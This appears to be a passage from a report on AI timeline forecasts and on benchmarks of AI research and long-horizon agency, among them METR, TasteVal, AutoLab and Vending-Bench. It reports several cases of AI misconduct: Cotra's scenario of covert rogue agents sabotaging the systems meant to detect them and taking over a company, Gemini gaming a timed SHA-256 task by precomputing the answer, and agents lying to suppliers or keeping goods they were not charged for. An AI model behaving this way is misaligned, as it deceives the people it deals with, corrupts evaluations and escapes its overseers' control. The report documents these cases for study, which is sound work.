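In August, even the model with Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The February date therefore comes from a small minority of runs. Discarding the runs that don't fit is the right procedure if the model is sound, but such an unlikely observation is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose somebody was 90% confident in the model and gave 10% to a rival on which a speed-up of this size had a 40% chance. The probability of the model being right and the speed-up occurring is 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036, and the same calculation for the rival gives 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so this person should now think the rival slightly more likely. The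 rival could imply an earlier or a later SAR.

Lifland and colleagues accept that the model went wrong and looked for the fault, but reached no firm conclusion. The estimate of 1.7 may also be too high. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that computing power for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the update in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

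### What "SAR before TED-AI" proves

A TED-AI must match the top experts at many kinds of work, including AI research, so its definition all but guarantees that it can't arrive before AI that matches the top AI researchers. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, an earlier work by the same group, makes the same point about its coding milestone, which can't come after SAR because coding is part of AI research. Someone who expected AI to run ordinary businesses for years before it could automate research would still have to put SAR before TED-AI.

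The model has no separate milestone for long-horizon agency. On software tasks, agency is measured by METR's time horizon, which helps to date the AC. In the rest of the economy, it is one of the many abilities that make up TED-AI. The date of TED-AI is therefore the latest that agency could arrive, and it could arrive long before then. The model also leaves out dangerous autonomy, so none of its dates would change if AI became able to escape its developers' control a year before the AC.

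Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a time horizon of years to decades on fairly hard software tasks that are easy to check and need little original thought. But it puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, up from about 15%. Its author evidently doesn't think that very long horizons on checkable tasks are enough to replace researchers.

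The definitions don't specify how long the gap between SAR and TED-AI will be. Lifland and colleagues expect it to be short, since they think there is a 35–65% chance that both will exist before 2028. Tadepalli objects that people with longer timelines disagree on exactly this point. They expect progress after SAR to depend on things outside the laboratory, such as collecting data about other kinds of work, and METR's assessment of Anthropic has no bearing on that. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but is undecided.

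His objection is sound as far as METR's evidence goes. Someone who expected SAR in 2032 and TED-AI ten years later could accept everything METR found, move SAR to 2027, and still not expect TED-AI until 2037. To shorten the gap, they would also have to accept the argument that automated research will soon give AI the abilities it still lacks. Kokotajlo accepted that argument in December 2025, even for AI's weakness at learning on the job.

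### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

Cotra forecasts what AI could do without people's help or consent. In a January 2026 essay, she thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. This milestone requires AI to be both capable enough and in use throughout the economy. If people still ran the power stations, the AI population would not be self-sufficient, even if AI could have run them. Cotra expects putting AI in place to add at most a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their own work.

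In Asterisk, Cotra debated the forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

They disagreed mainly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are not very useful chiefly because of their poor "brains", which training can improve. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a robot that breaks down every week is useless in most jobs. Even after somebody builds a robot as good as a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones into use. Six years earlier, he had seen small delivery robots working well on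 pavements and expected them to be everywhere soon. Their maker has grown a great deal since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

Lee's other argument concerned knowledge that nobody has written down. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies will have trained AI on this work by then, because automating it is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She added that AI might do without humanoid robots by designing tiny machines that copy themselves, perhaps partly biological ones. Lee accepted that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way, but thought it might take decades.

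Lee and Cotra disagreed less about a weaker milestone, in which AI makes all the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the manual work it can't. Lee thought this could become technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hoped people would refuse to live that way. He believed it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra thought it might eventually take only thousands, which would make AI dangerous much sooner because it could coerce or win over a group that small. Lee's median of 50 years is therefore not an estimate of when AI could first become dangerous.

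Cotra expects automated research to come before self-sufficiency. In her milestones essay for Planned Obsolescence, she expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years. Parity, when AI is more important to the work than people, could follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would need far less data to learn new skills, including how to run mines and factories. Self-sufficiency would then mostly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places. The definitions also allow the reverse order, since AI could in principle maintain power stations and chip factories without being able to improve its own design.

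### Cotra on agents outside their developers' control

Cotra made a much shorter-term forecast after about 700 OpenAI agents jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. In a text she expanded on 30 August, she wrote that within six months, or by around the end of February 2027, frontier agents would likely be able to establish a covert, persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company.

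Cotra described how a takeover might follow. The hidden agents could recruit newer models and sabotage the systems meant to detect them, while the company handed over more of its work to AI. Eventually the agents might control the company and the development of its next models. She considered this plausible but did not predict it within six months or give it any other date. Her forecast is also about what agents could do, although she thought that another jump in the scale, ambition and deceptiveness of their misbehaviour could lead them to try.

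This kind of autonomy requires far less than self-sufficiency, because the agents would run on the company's own chips while people unknowingly supplied their electricity. The agents would also not need to be better researchers than the company's staff.

Cotra forecasts a first form of dangerous autonomy in early 2027, parity in AI research around 2030 and self-sufficiency by 2036. Her dates for AI research are the weakest of these, since she gave them in April, months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. If Lifland and colleagues are right about SAR, the gap between dangerous autonomy and research parity could shrink to less than a year, or SAR could come first.

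| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AC | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) | August 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
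| METR | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 | February 2026 |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research | Slightly under 30% by the end of 2028 | 2026 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI research | About four years away | April 2026 |
| Cotra | Ability to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment in an AI company | Likely within six months | August 2026 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within ten years | January 2026 |
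| Lee, in Asterisk | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years | After January 2026 |

Mowshowitz's forecast of SAR is directly comparable with the one from Lifland and colleagues, because both were made in the same month about the same milestone. Cotra's and Lee's forecasts of self-sufficient AI are also directly comparable. METR's 99% milestone differs from SAR because research could still depend on people for the last 1%.

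Subtracting the August dates for AC from the November dates for SAR would not give the gap between them, because Lifland changed his forecasts in between. In August his median for AC was January 2030. Three months later he expected SAR in 2027, even though SAR includes the ability to code. He had changed the dates but kept the milestones in the same order. The SAR and TED-AI forecasts can be compared, but they only indicate how long the gap between those two milestones might be.

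Cotra's forecasts of parity and of rogue deployments are the most useful pair for judging whether automated research or dangerous autonomy comes first, because the same person made both and neither milestone includes the other. However, she made them four months apart, and parity is about how much a company would lose without its researchers, while the rogue deployment forecast is about what agents could do if they tried.

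## Test results on AI research tasks

In November 2024 METR published RE-Bench, an early comparison of AI agents with human experts on AI research engineering. It had seven open-ended problems, such as speeding up a program that runs on a graphics chip, or working out from small experiments how best to train a larger model. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. When both had two hours in total per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The 2024 agents, since superseded, started fast but gained little from extra time.

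### METR's update of November 2026

METR later used RE-Bench problems in its time-horizon suite, but by early 2026 the best models could solve nearly all of the suite's tasks. METR estimated that only 19 of the suite's software tasks would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because so few tasks were hard enough for the model to fail.

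On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new test suite, which adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons double about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had calculated a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019. Horizons grow about tenfold in a year at the new rate, compared with less than fourfold at the older one.

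The new figures are roughly consistent. The longest horizon grew from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours about 20 months later, which is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. That is a little slower than one every 3.6 months, but the change of tasks could easily account for the difference. The change also makes older forecasts hard to score. In January Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, and she raised her guess to more than 100 after seeing Opus 4.6. The measured 27 hours looks much closer to her first guess, but she was forecasting performance on tasks like those in the old suite, and a model may well have a shorter horizon on the harder new ones.

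Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. The significance of this result depends on how experienced those people were. The people METR hired for the older suite averaged about five years of relevant experience, and those who did the machine learning tasks had less than those who did the software tasks. If METR's new recruits are similar, and equally new to each project, matching them is well short of SAR.

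A model with a 50% success rate may also fail some tasks every time. METR found that GPT-5, on tasks about as long as its horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If newer models show the same pattern at 27 hours, they will fail some tasks of that length however often they try, and a laboratory without human engineers would have to find a way around those tasks.

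Cotra suggests that the time horizon may lose its meaning at about this point. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can divide up a month-long software project fairly well. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some might plan a project of any length while others carried out the parts. At the current doubling time, the 50% horizon would pass 80 hours in less than six months, although doing such tasks consistently is much harder. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because people on a long project rely on an understanding of the whole that they never write down. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

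The time horizon therefore covers the engineering part of research, on problems that somebody else has already defined. METR's tests before a model's release add some evidence on optimisation. One of them is a low-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. In September METR (2026) used it on Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Results on the same task were one of METR's main reasons for judging Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable work. METR (2026) was uncertain but still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. (Anthropic was able to review and edit both summaries before METR signed them off.)

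### Tasks that need judgment

The November update also included work that no program can score. In one task, models had to design a new test of AI systems, and METR's researchers marked the designs. This is a realistic piece of AI research, since laboratories need tests that show whether a model has improved in order to direct their experiments. Designing a test is also more like choosing a research problem than coding is, because the designer has to decide what is worth finding out.

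Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also quotes METR as rating newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These statements conflict if the bar was usefulness, but not if a design could clear it by being competent without being something METR would want to use. The finding that no design was useful leaves out a considerable improvement within a year, and Kinniment and colleagues report that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

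In another task, people scored philosophical arguments better than models did. METR's September evaluation of Opus 5.5 used similar material, a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated. No experiment can show that a philosophical argument is bad, so a model has to recognise the flaw by reading. Researchers need the same skill to decide whether a proposal makes sense before using a month's computing power on it. However, philosophy differs from AI research, and a model might judge AI research proposals better.

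Neither task's results are enough to estimate a growth rate. Moving from "clearly below" a standard to "borderline above" it is progress, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades, and the judges may disagree about where the standard lies. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish. According to Newsroom America, the results did not surprise Sayash Kapoor, whose own study found agents weak at open-ended research.

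Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it tried six models on tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. Epoch studies AI but does not build it, so the results are weak evidence of whether the models could run experiments in a laboratory. They do make it less likely that only METR's markers would find this weakness.

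### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Most tests of AI research measure choosing experiments and coding them together, so an agent may fail because it chose a poor experiment or because it wrote bad code for a good one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a set of eight research tasks, separates the two skills. The model under test acts as a researcher who describes experiments in words and never writes the code. A second AI agent, always Opus 4.8, writes and runs every experiment and reports the results. The researcher then draws its conclusions and proposes the next experiment.

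The tasks include choosing training data, training language models and making them resist hostile prompts. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computation on one H100, a chip widely used to train AI, and 120 hours of real time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The experts had the same coding agent and budgets, and were paid to read up on the field beforehand, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret them. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

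Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, in the sense that it needed less computing time to get equally good results. For a single pair of runs the calculation is

M = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

where s is the final score of the weaker run, and each C is the computing time in which that side reached s. If the expert finished with a certain score after 40 hours and the model got there in 20, then M is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn took the geometric mean over runs and then over tasks. A value of 2.3 corresponds to reaching the expert's final result in about 17 hours instead of 40.

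An efficiency of 2.3 doesn't mean that the result is 2.3 times as good. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 whenever the computing time doubles, and reaches 1 at 40 hours. A model that is always 0.1 ahead will reach 1 after 20 hours, so its efficiency is 2, but its score at 40 hours will be only 10% higher than the expert's. Models can therefore get much faster at matching experts while their final results improve more slowly, as they have on TasteVal. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

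The 95% confidence interval for the 2.3 figure is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because models did far better on some tasks than on others. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed the result. The comparison is with the best of about three people per task, who worked without the AI help they would normally have. But an attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, so a laboratory could pay for about 30 Opus 5.5 attempts for the price of one expert attempt.

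Models have also become better at using a long budget, which was their weakness in 2024. After the first 30 hours of computation, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved on their chosen solution, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. The best experts still handled evidence better. They first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

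None of the solutions contained a really new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of them with the published literature, and it found that most of the good ones combined known techniques. It also searched about 1,600 experiments from the best runs, including failures, and found no inventions there. The human experts' solutions contained no inventions either; 20% were standard recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% were modifications. Combining known methods is evidently a good strategy for both humans and AI when they have 40 hours and one chip, so the test can't show which would do better on a problem that required a new idea.

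TasteVal and METR's judgment tasks seem to give conflicting evidence about whether AI has research taste. The main reason is probably that a researcher in TasteVal receives a problem and a quick, reliable score, while METR's models had to decide for themselves what a good test would be, and human experts marked their answers. Jaffe and Sherburn tested an intermediate case. In four of their tasks, they hid the score, its formula and the data for checking progress, so the models had to build their own measure of success. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 of the expert standard, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

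With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the models because the experts could see their scores. But one would expect a drop if AI's taste depends partly on having a score to follow. If Opus 5.5 lost the same proportion as Opus 5.0, it would be at about 1.1, still level with experts who could see their scores. The measures the models made for themselves also differed in quality. Opus 4.5 usually set aside part of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly, whereas Opus 5.0 often looked for public data resembling what it thought the hidden test contained. Making such a measure is a small version of METR's task of designing an evaluation, on which the newer model also did better.

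Models are improving more slowly at predicting the results of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the description of an experiment and the scores of earlier ones, then asked them to predict the new score. Models have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and the best prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030. Better prediction therefore probably doesn't fully explain an efficiency that doubles every three months.

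TasteVal directly measures how fast taste improves. Putting its growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model raises the probability that better taste alone would sustain a runaway process from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste improves as fast in a large laboratory, where thousands of chips run experiments side by side, as it does on one chip with a score that usually arrives within ten minutes. It also assumes that the ability to choose problems, which TasteVal doesn't measure, improves as fast as the ability to choose experiments.

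### AutoLab and long optimisation runs

AutoLab tests coding and experiment choice together. In each of its 36 tasks, an agent has between 2 and 12 hours to improve a program or training procedure that works but performs poorly. Fifteen tasks involve speeding up basic software such as sorting or compression, ten are algorithmic puzzles, seven involve developing AI models, and four involve programs for graphics chips. In *AUTOLAB*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models three times on every task.

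For tasks about speed, the score is

s = ½ · log(m_B / m) / log(m_B / m_R)

where m_B is the running time of the original program, m_R that of an expert's improved version and m that of the agent's. If the original takes 100 seconds and the expert's version takes 10, an agent whose version also takes 10 seconds scores 0.5, and one that gets down to a second scores 1. Other tasks use a linear scale on which equalling the expert already scores 1. An average over all 36 tasks therefore ranks the models but does not show whether they are above or below human level.

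Anthropic's Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68, and the next-best model averaged 0.50. Persistence in measuring, editing and measuring again best predicted a high score, and the quality of the first attempt mattered less. Some agents stopped after a brief look around with hours left, while others used all their time and had no valid program to submit. GPT-5.4, an otherwise strong model, averaged only 0.36, and Xu and colleagues attribute such results to causes other than coding ability. These are failures of long-horizon agency, and they lowered the models' scores on research tasks. This somewhat supports the view that research requires agency, even when a program can score every step.

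The follow-up study *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) used the same 36 tasks to find out where runs go wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues ran seven models three times on each task in June and early July, for a total of 756 runs. They divided the work into finding a good direction, turning it into a working program, and responding to results, which includes keeping improvements and recovering from changes that make matters worse. Each part has a score between 0 and 1, based on the record of the run and not on anyone's opinion.

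The agents were good at writing programs that worked, scoring from 0.88 to 0.97. Their weak point depended on the task. On graphics chip tasks, they had trouble finding a good direction, averaging 0.37, but they usually kept an improvement once they found it. When developing AI models, they almost always produced something that ran (0.985), but had their lowest score for responding to results (0.743). On these tasks, which are the most like AI research, the agents had more trouble keeping gains than making changes.

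Repeated runs of the same model differed a good deal. The gap between the strongest and weakest of the seven models was 0.237 when Li and colleagues averaged each model's three runs, but only 0.122 when they counted its best run. The weaker models could often find a competitive solution, but did so less reliably. For checkable research, a laboratory can solve this problem fairly easily by running three copies and using a program to choose the best result, but it can't do this for open-ended work.

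Models can also reach similar final scores in different ways. GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro finished almost level, at 0.663 and 0.652. Gemini already had 84% of its eventual best score at the first evaluation and then went through only two or three rounds of changes on average. GPT-5.5 started at 45% of its best and went through ten. Extra time would probably help GPT-5.5 more, which can't be seen from the final scores alone.

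Li and colleagues also tested how much the agents learned by erasing an agent's memory and notes halfway through a run, leaving it the current program, and comparing its next version with that of an agent that remembered everything. Memory helped six of the seven models, by 0.036 for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and by 0.145 for the much weaker LongCat-2.0. Lessons from one task were less dependable on another. Opus 4.7 spent six rounds storing results for reuse on a task whose inputs rarely repeated. Gemini learned a shortcut and applied it to a task about speeding up a standard calculation called SHA-256. It computed the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed run, which raised the score by 0.62 without making the calculation faster.

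In another experiment, Opus 4.8 studied how LongCat-2.0 behaved on three tasks, then rewrote the software and standing instructions around it. Opus settled on three rules: find out what the scoring rewards, try a bigger change when progress stops, and restore the best version before finishing. Average scores rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on similar ones, but did not clearly rise on other kinds of task. In this small example, an AI doing research gave another system some of the agency it lacked. The poor transfer suggests that an automated researcher would need a wide range of practice tasks to produce general agency.

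As in TasteVal, original methods were rare. Of the 252 best solutions, one for each model and task, only three used an approach that Li and colleagues accepted as new after checking by hand. There was no comparable count for human experts. The models in both AutoLab studies are several generations behind the best current ones, so their scores show what models could do in mid-2026 at the latest. The studies are now useful mainly for showing which failures to look for.

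### Which parts of research the tests reach

In all of these tests, people chose the problem. An AutoLab agent can't decide that sorting is fast enough and work on something else, and a TasteVal researcher can't abandon its question for a more promising one. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended research also received their two questions from people. METR's evaluation-design task comes closest to testing problem choice, since the designer must decide what to measure, but METR had already decided that it wanted a new evaluation. Nobody has yet measured whether AI can choose a research programme that still looks worthwhile a year later, and scoring such a test would take about a year.

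| Part of research | Best current result | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Horizons of up to 27 hours on checkable tasks, with models usually matching or beating the people tested (Kinniment and colleagues) | Unclear goals, and knowledge of a project built up over months |
| Optimisation | Models usually match or beat the people tested (Kinniment and colleagues). On AutoLab, Opus 4.7 led an older group of models with an average of 0.74 out of 1 (Li and colleagues) | Deciding what deserves to be optimised |
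| Experiment choice | Opus 5.5 needs 1/2.3 of the computing time of the best expert on each task (Jaffe and Sherburn) | Choosing the problem, large-scale experiments, and usually working without a quick score |
| Problem choice | No direct test. On the nearest task, designing an evaluation, Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", but METR's staff reportedly found no AI design useful (Newsroom America) | Choosing a line of research and finding out later whether it was worth the effort |

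## Test results on open-ended long tasks

Running a shop is a more open-ended task than speeding up a program. A shopkeeper rarely gets a quick score, and conditions change as suppliers raise prices and customers lose interest. Consequences build up, so money wasted in March can't buy stock in April. The shopkeeper also has to remember what they have ordered and promised, and recover when a delivery fails. A task is open-ended to the extent that it has these properties.

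A large memory is not enough for such work. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) separate three things that researchers often confuse. A task has a *long horizon* if it takes many decisions, a model has a *long context* if it can take in a lot of text at once, and a system has *long-term memory* if information from one session is still available in a later one. An agent with a short context can finish a long task if it keeps good notes, and even an agent with a huge context may start every session without any information from the last.

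### A simulated year of business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, created Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson (2025) reported that every model failed in some runs. Some agents misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and others became absorbed in something irrelevant and rarely recovered. The failures were not clearly connected to when a model's context filled up, which suggests that running out of memory did not cause them.

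The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harsher. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It looks for suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, stocks the vending machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, reliable ones go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over several runs. An agent can follow its balance during the year, but it can't tell from the balance which decision helped.

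In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The record has risen almost linearly, by about $822 a month.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000. The best model makes about a quarter of that. If scores keep rising by $822 a month, closing the gap would take (63,000 − 16,484)/822, or about 57 months. Both the $63,000 and the 57 months are shaky, because the first is only an estimate and the second assumes a straight line, which is a poor guide to the next five years. Single models can jump well ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, up from $9,619 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain that would take almost six months at the trend rate.

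Strong general capability does not guarantee a good result. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability, came only twelfth, with $9,628. Andon Labs found that it recognized the simulation as a test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount, and it bargained weakly, paying about 40% more for the same goods. It also had trouble remembering things, and Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the poor score. Some suspicion was sensible, since some of the simulated suppliers do cheat, but the result is a doubtful guide to how Fable would treat real customers.

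The scores are also weak evidence that research and agency don't depend on a single underlying ability. If they did, Opus 5.5 should have done better than its predecessor, Opus 5, at both. Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best human experts to choose experiments in TasteVal, but it made $9,235 with the vending machine, while Opus 5 made $11,182. The evidence is weak because the uncertainty in Opus 5's average is about $2,100, more than the difference between the two.

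Some of the money the models made came from dishonesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. GPT-6 Astra earned more than either and never lied, so a high score does not require lying. Backlund and Petersson point out that many scenarios of dangerous AI depend on the ability to acquire capital, which Vending-Bench measures directly.

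### Long technical jobs against the clock

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. In many of them, the agent has to repair a deliberately broken project, such as one that detects extreme weather in climate data or one that reconstructs tables from scanned documents. The agent has 90 minutes for each task, and an average run takes 239 rounds of commands and responses.

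Each task has several parts, and the score is their weighted average:

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here r is the score for one part, between 0 and 1, and w is its weight. An agent that completes four of five equally weighted parts and half of the fifth gets R = 0.9, which fails because a pass requires at least 0.95. Agents can see a few simple checks while they work, but most of the marks in the repair tasks come from hidden checks with harder data. An agent must therefore look for faults that no error message reveals.

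xAI's Grok 4.5 passed the most tasks, 13 of 46 (28.3%). GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 passed seven each, and the average model passed about three. Li and colleagues have published only one round of scores, so the only sign of a trend is the difference between successive models. The older Grok 4.20 passed none and GPT-5.4 passed one, but GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.5. The test did not include any Anthropic models, and OpenAI, xAI and Google have all released newer models than the ones tested.

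In 79% of the failed runs, the agent was still working when time ran out, so the test measures speed as well as persistence. But these agents were mostly far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model, and a few more minutes would not have been enough. In another 19%, the agent ended the run itself, sometimes when the task was nearly complete. On one task, seven models declared themselves finished with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left.

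The models rank quite differently on Vending-Bench 2. Grok 4.5 made only $3,887 with the vending machine, while GPT-5.6 Sol made $9,619. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 passed just one of the 46 technical tasks but made $8,314. Part of the difference may come from the *harness*, the software that runs a model's commands and manages its notes. According to Chen and colleagues, the harness often limits how long a task an agent can finish. Even so, neither test alone is an adequate measure of long-horizon agency.

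### Computer use, professional work and freelance projects

Three better-known tests cover office and freelance work. OSWorld (2024) has 369 tasks in ordinary computer programs, such as editing a spreadsheet, and a script checks the result. In OpenAI's GDPval (September 2025), AI models produce finished pieces of professional work from 44 occupations. Experts compare each one with a professional's version without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published a month later, has 240 real freelance projects. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

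On OSWorld, the best model succeeded on about 12% of tasks in April 2024, compared with 72% for people. By September 2025, the best score on a corrected version was above 60%. On GDPval, the best model equalled or beat a human professional in just under half of comparisons in September 2025, and in about 71% that December. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. These results are about a year old or older, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

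The gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is still instructive because their first results came out within weeks of each other. GDPval tasks take a professional about seven hours on average and come with the necessary materials. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects took people nearly 29 hours on average, and a client has to accept the whole result. Length is only one possible explanation for the gap, since many of the projects also required video, animation or 3D design, which agents handled badly. All three tests cover only some of what makes a task open-ended, because conditions don't change during the work, as they would if a supplier went bankrupt.

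### Shops and businesses in the real world

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs ran Project Vend, in which a modified version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. At first Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let mischievous employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It did better in a second phase. But as IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes, that phase introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and new roles all at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

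Real customers can also be more inventive than simulated ones. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal manipulated another of Andon Labs' AI-run vending machines into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt. In September 2026, the company's AI-run store in San Francisco had too few customers and was losing money fast, according to a visitor's report shared in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

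The AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage started in April 2025, gives several agents a computer each, a shared chat and an open-ended goal. The first goal was to raise money for charity, and the agents brought in about $2,000 in a month. Viewers could talk to them at the time, so they had more help than the definition of long-horizon agency allows.

The most recent trial also left the choice of business to the agents. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses, and all 15 lost money. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a website and email. It could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something that customers couldn't simply get from a chatbot.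 The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for a little over three days.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Fable, which had been very suspicious in the simulation, was the only steady seller. Its customers included builders who needed reports for permits and families who needed funeral programmes at short notice. But it spent heavily on advertising, and only 1.7% of people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

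These losses are weaker evidence of incompetence than they look. Many human-run businesses would also lose money in their first three days, and Andon Labs had no human competitors to compare the agents with. The trial was too short to test what matters most for long-horizon agency, such as whether Fable would have cut its advertising in the second month. But it showed that current models can choose a business, build it and find a few paying customers within days.

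### Weeks of work with a proof checker

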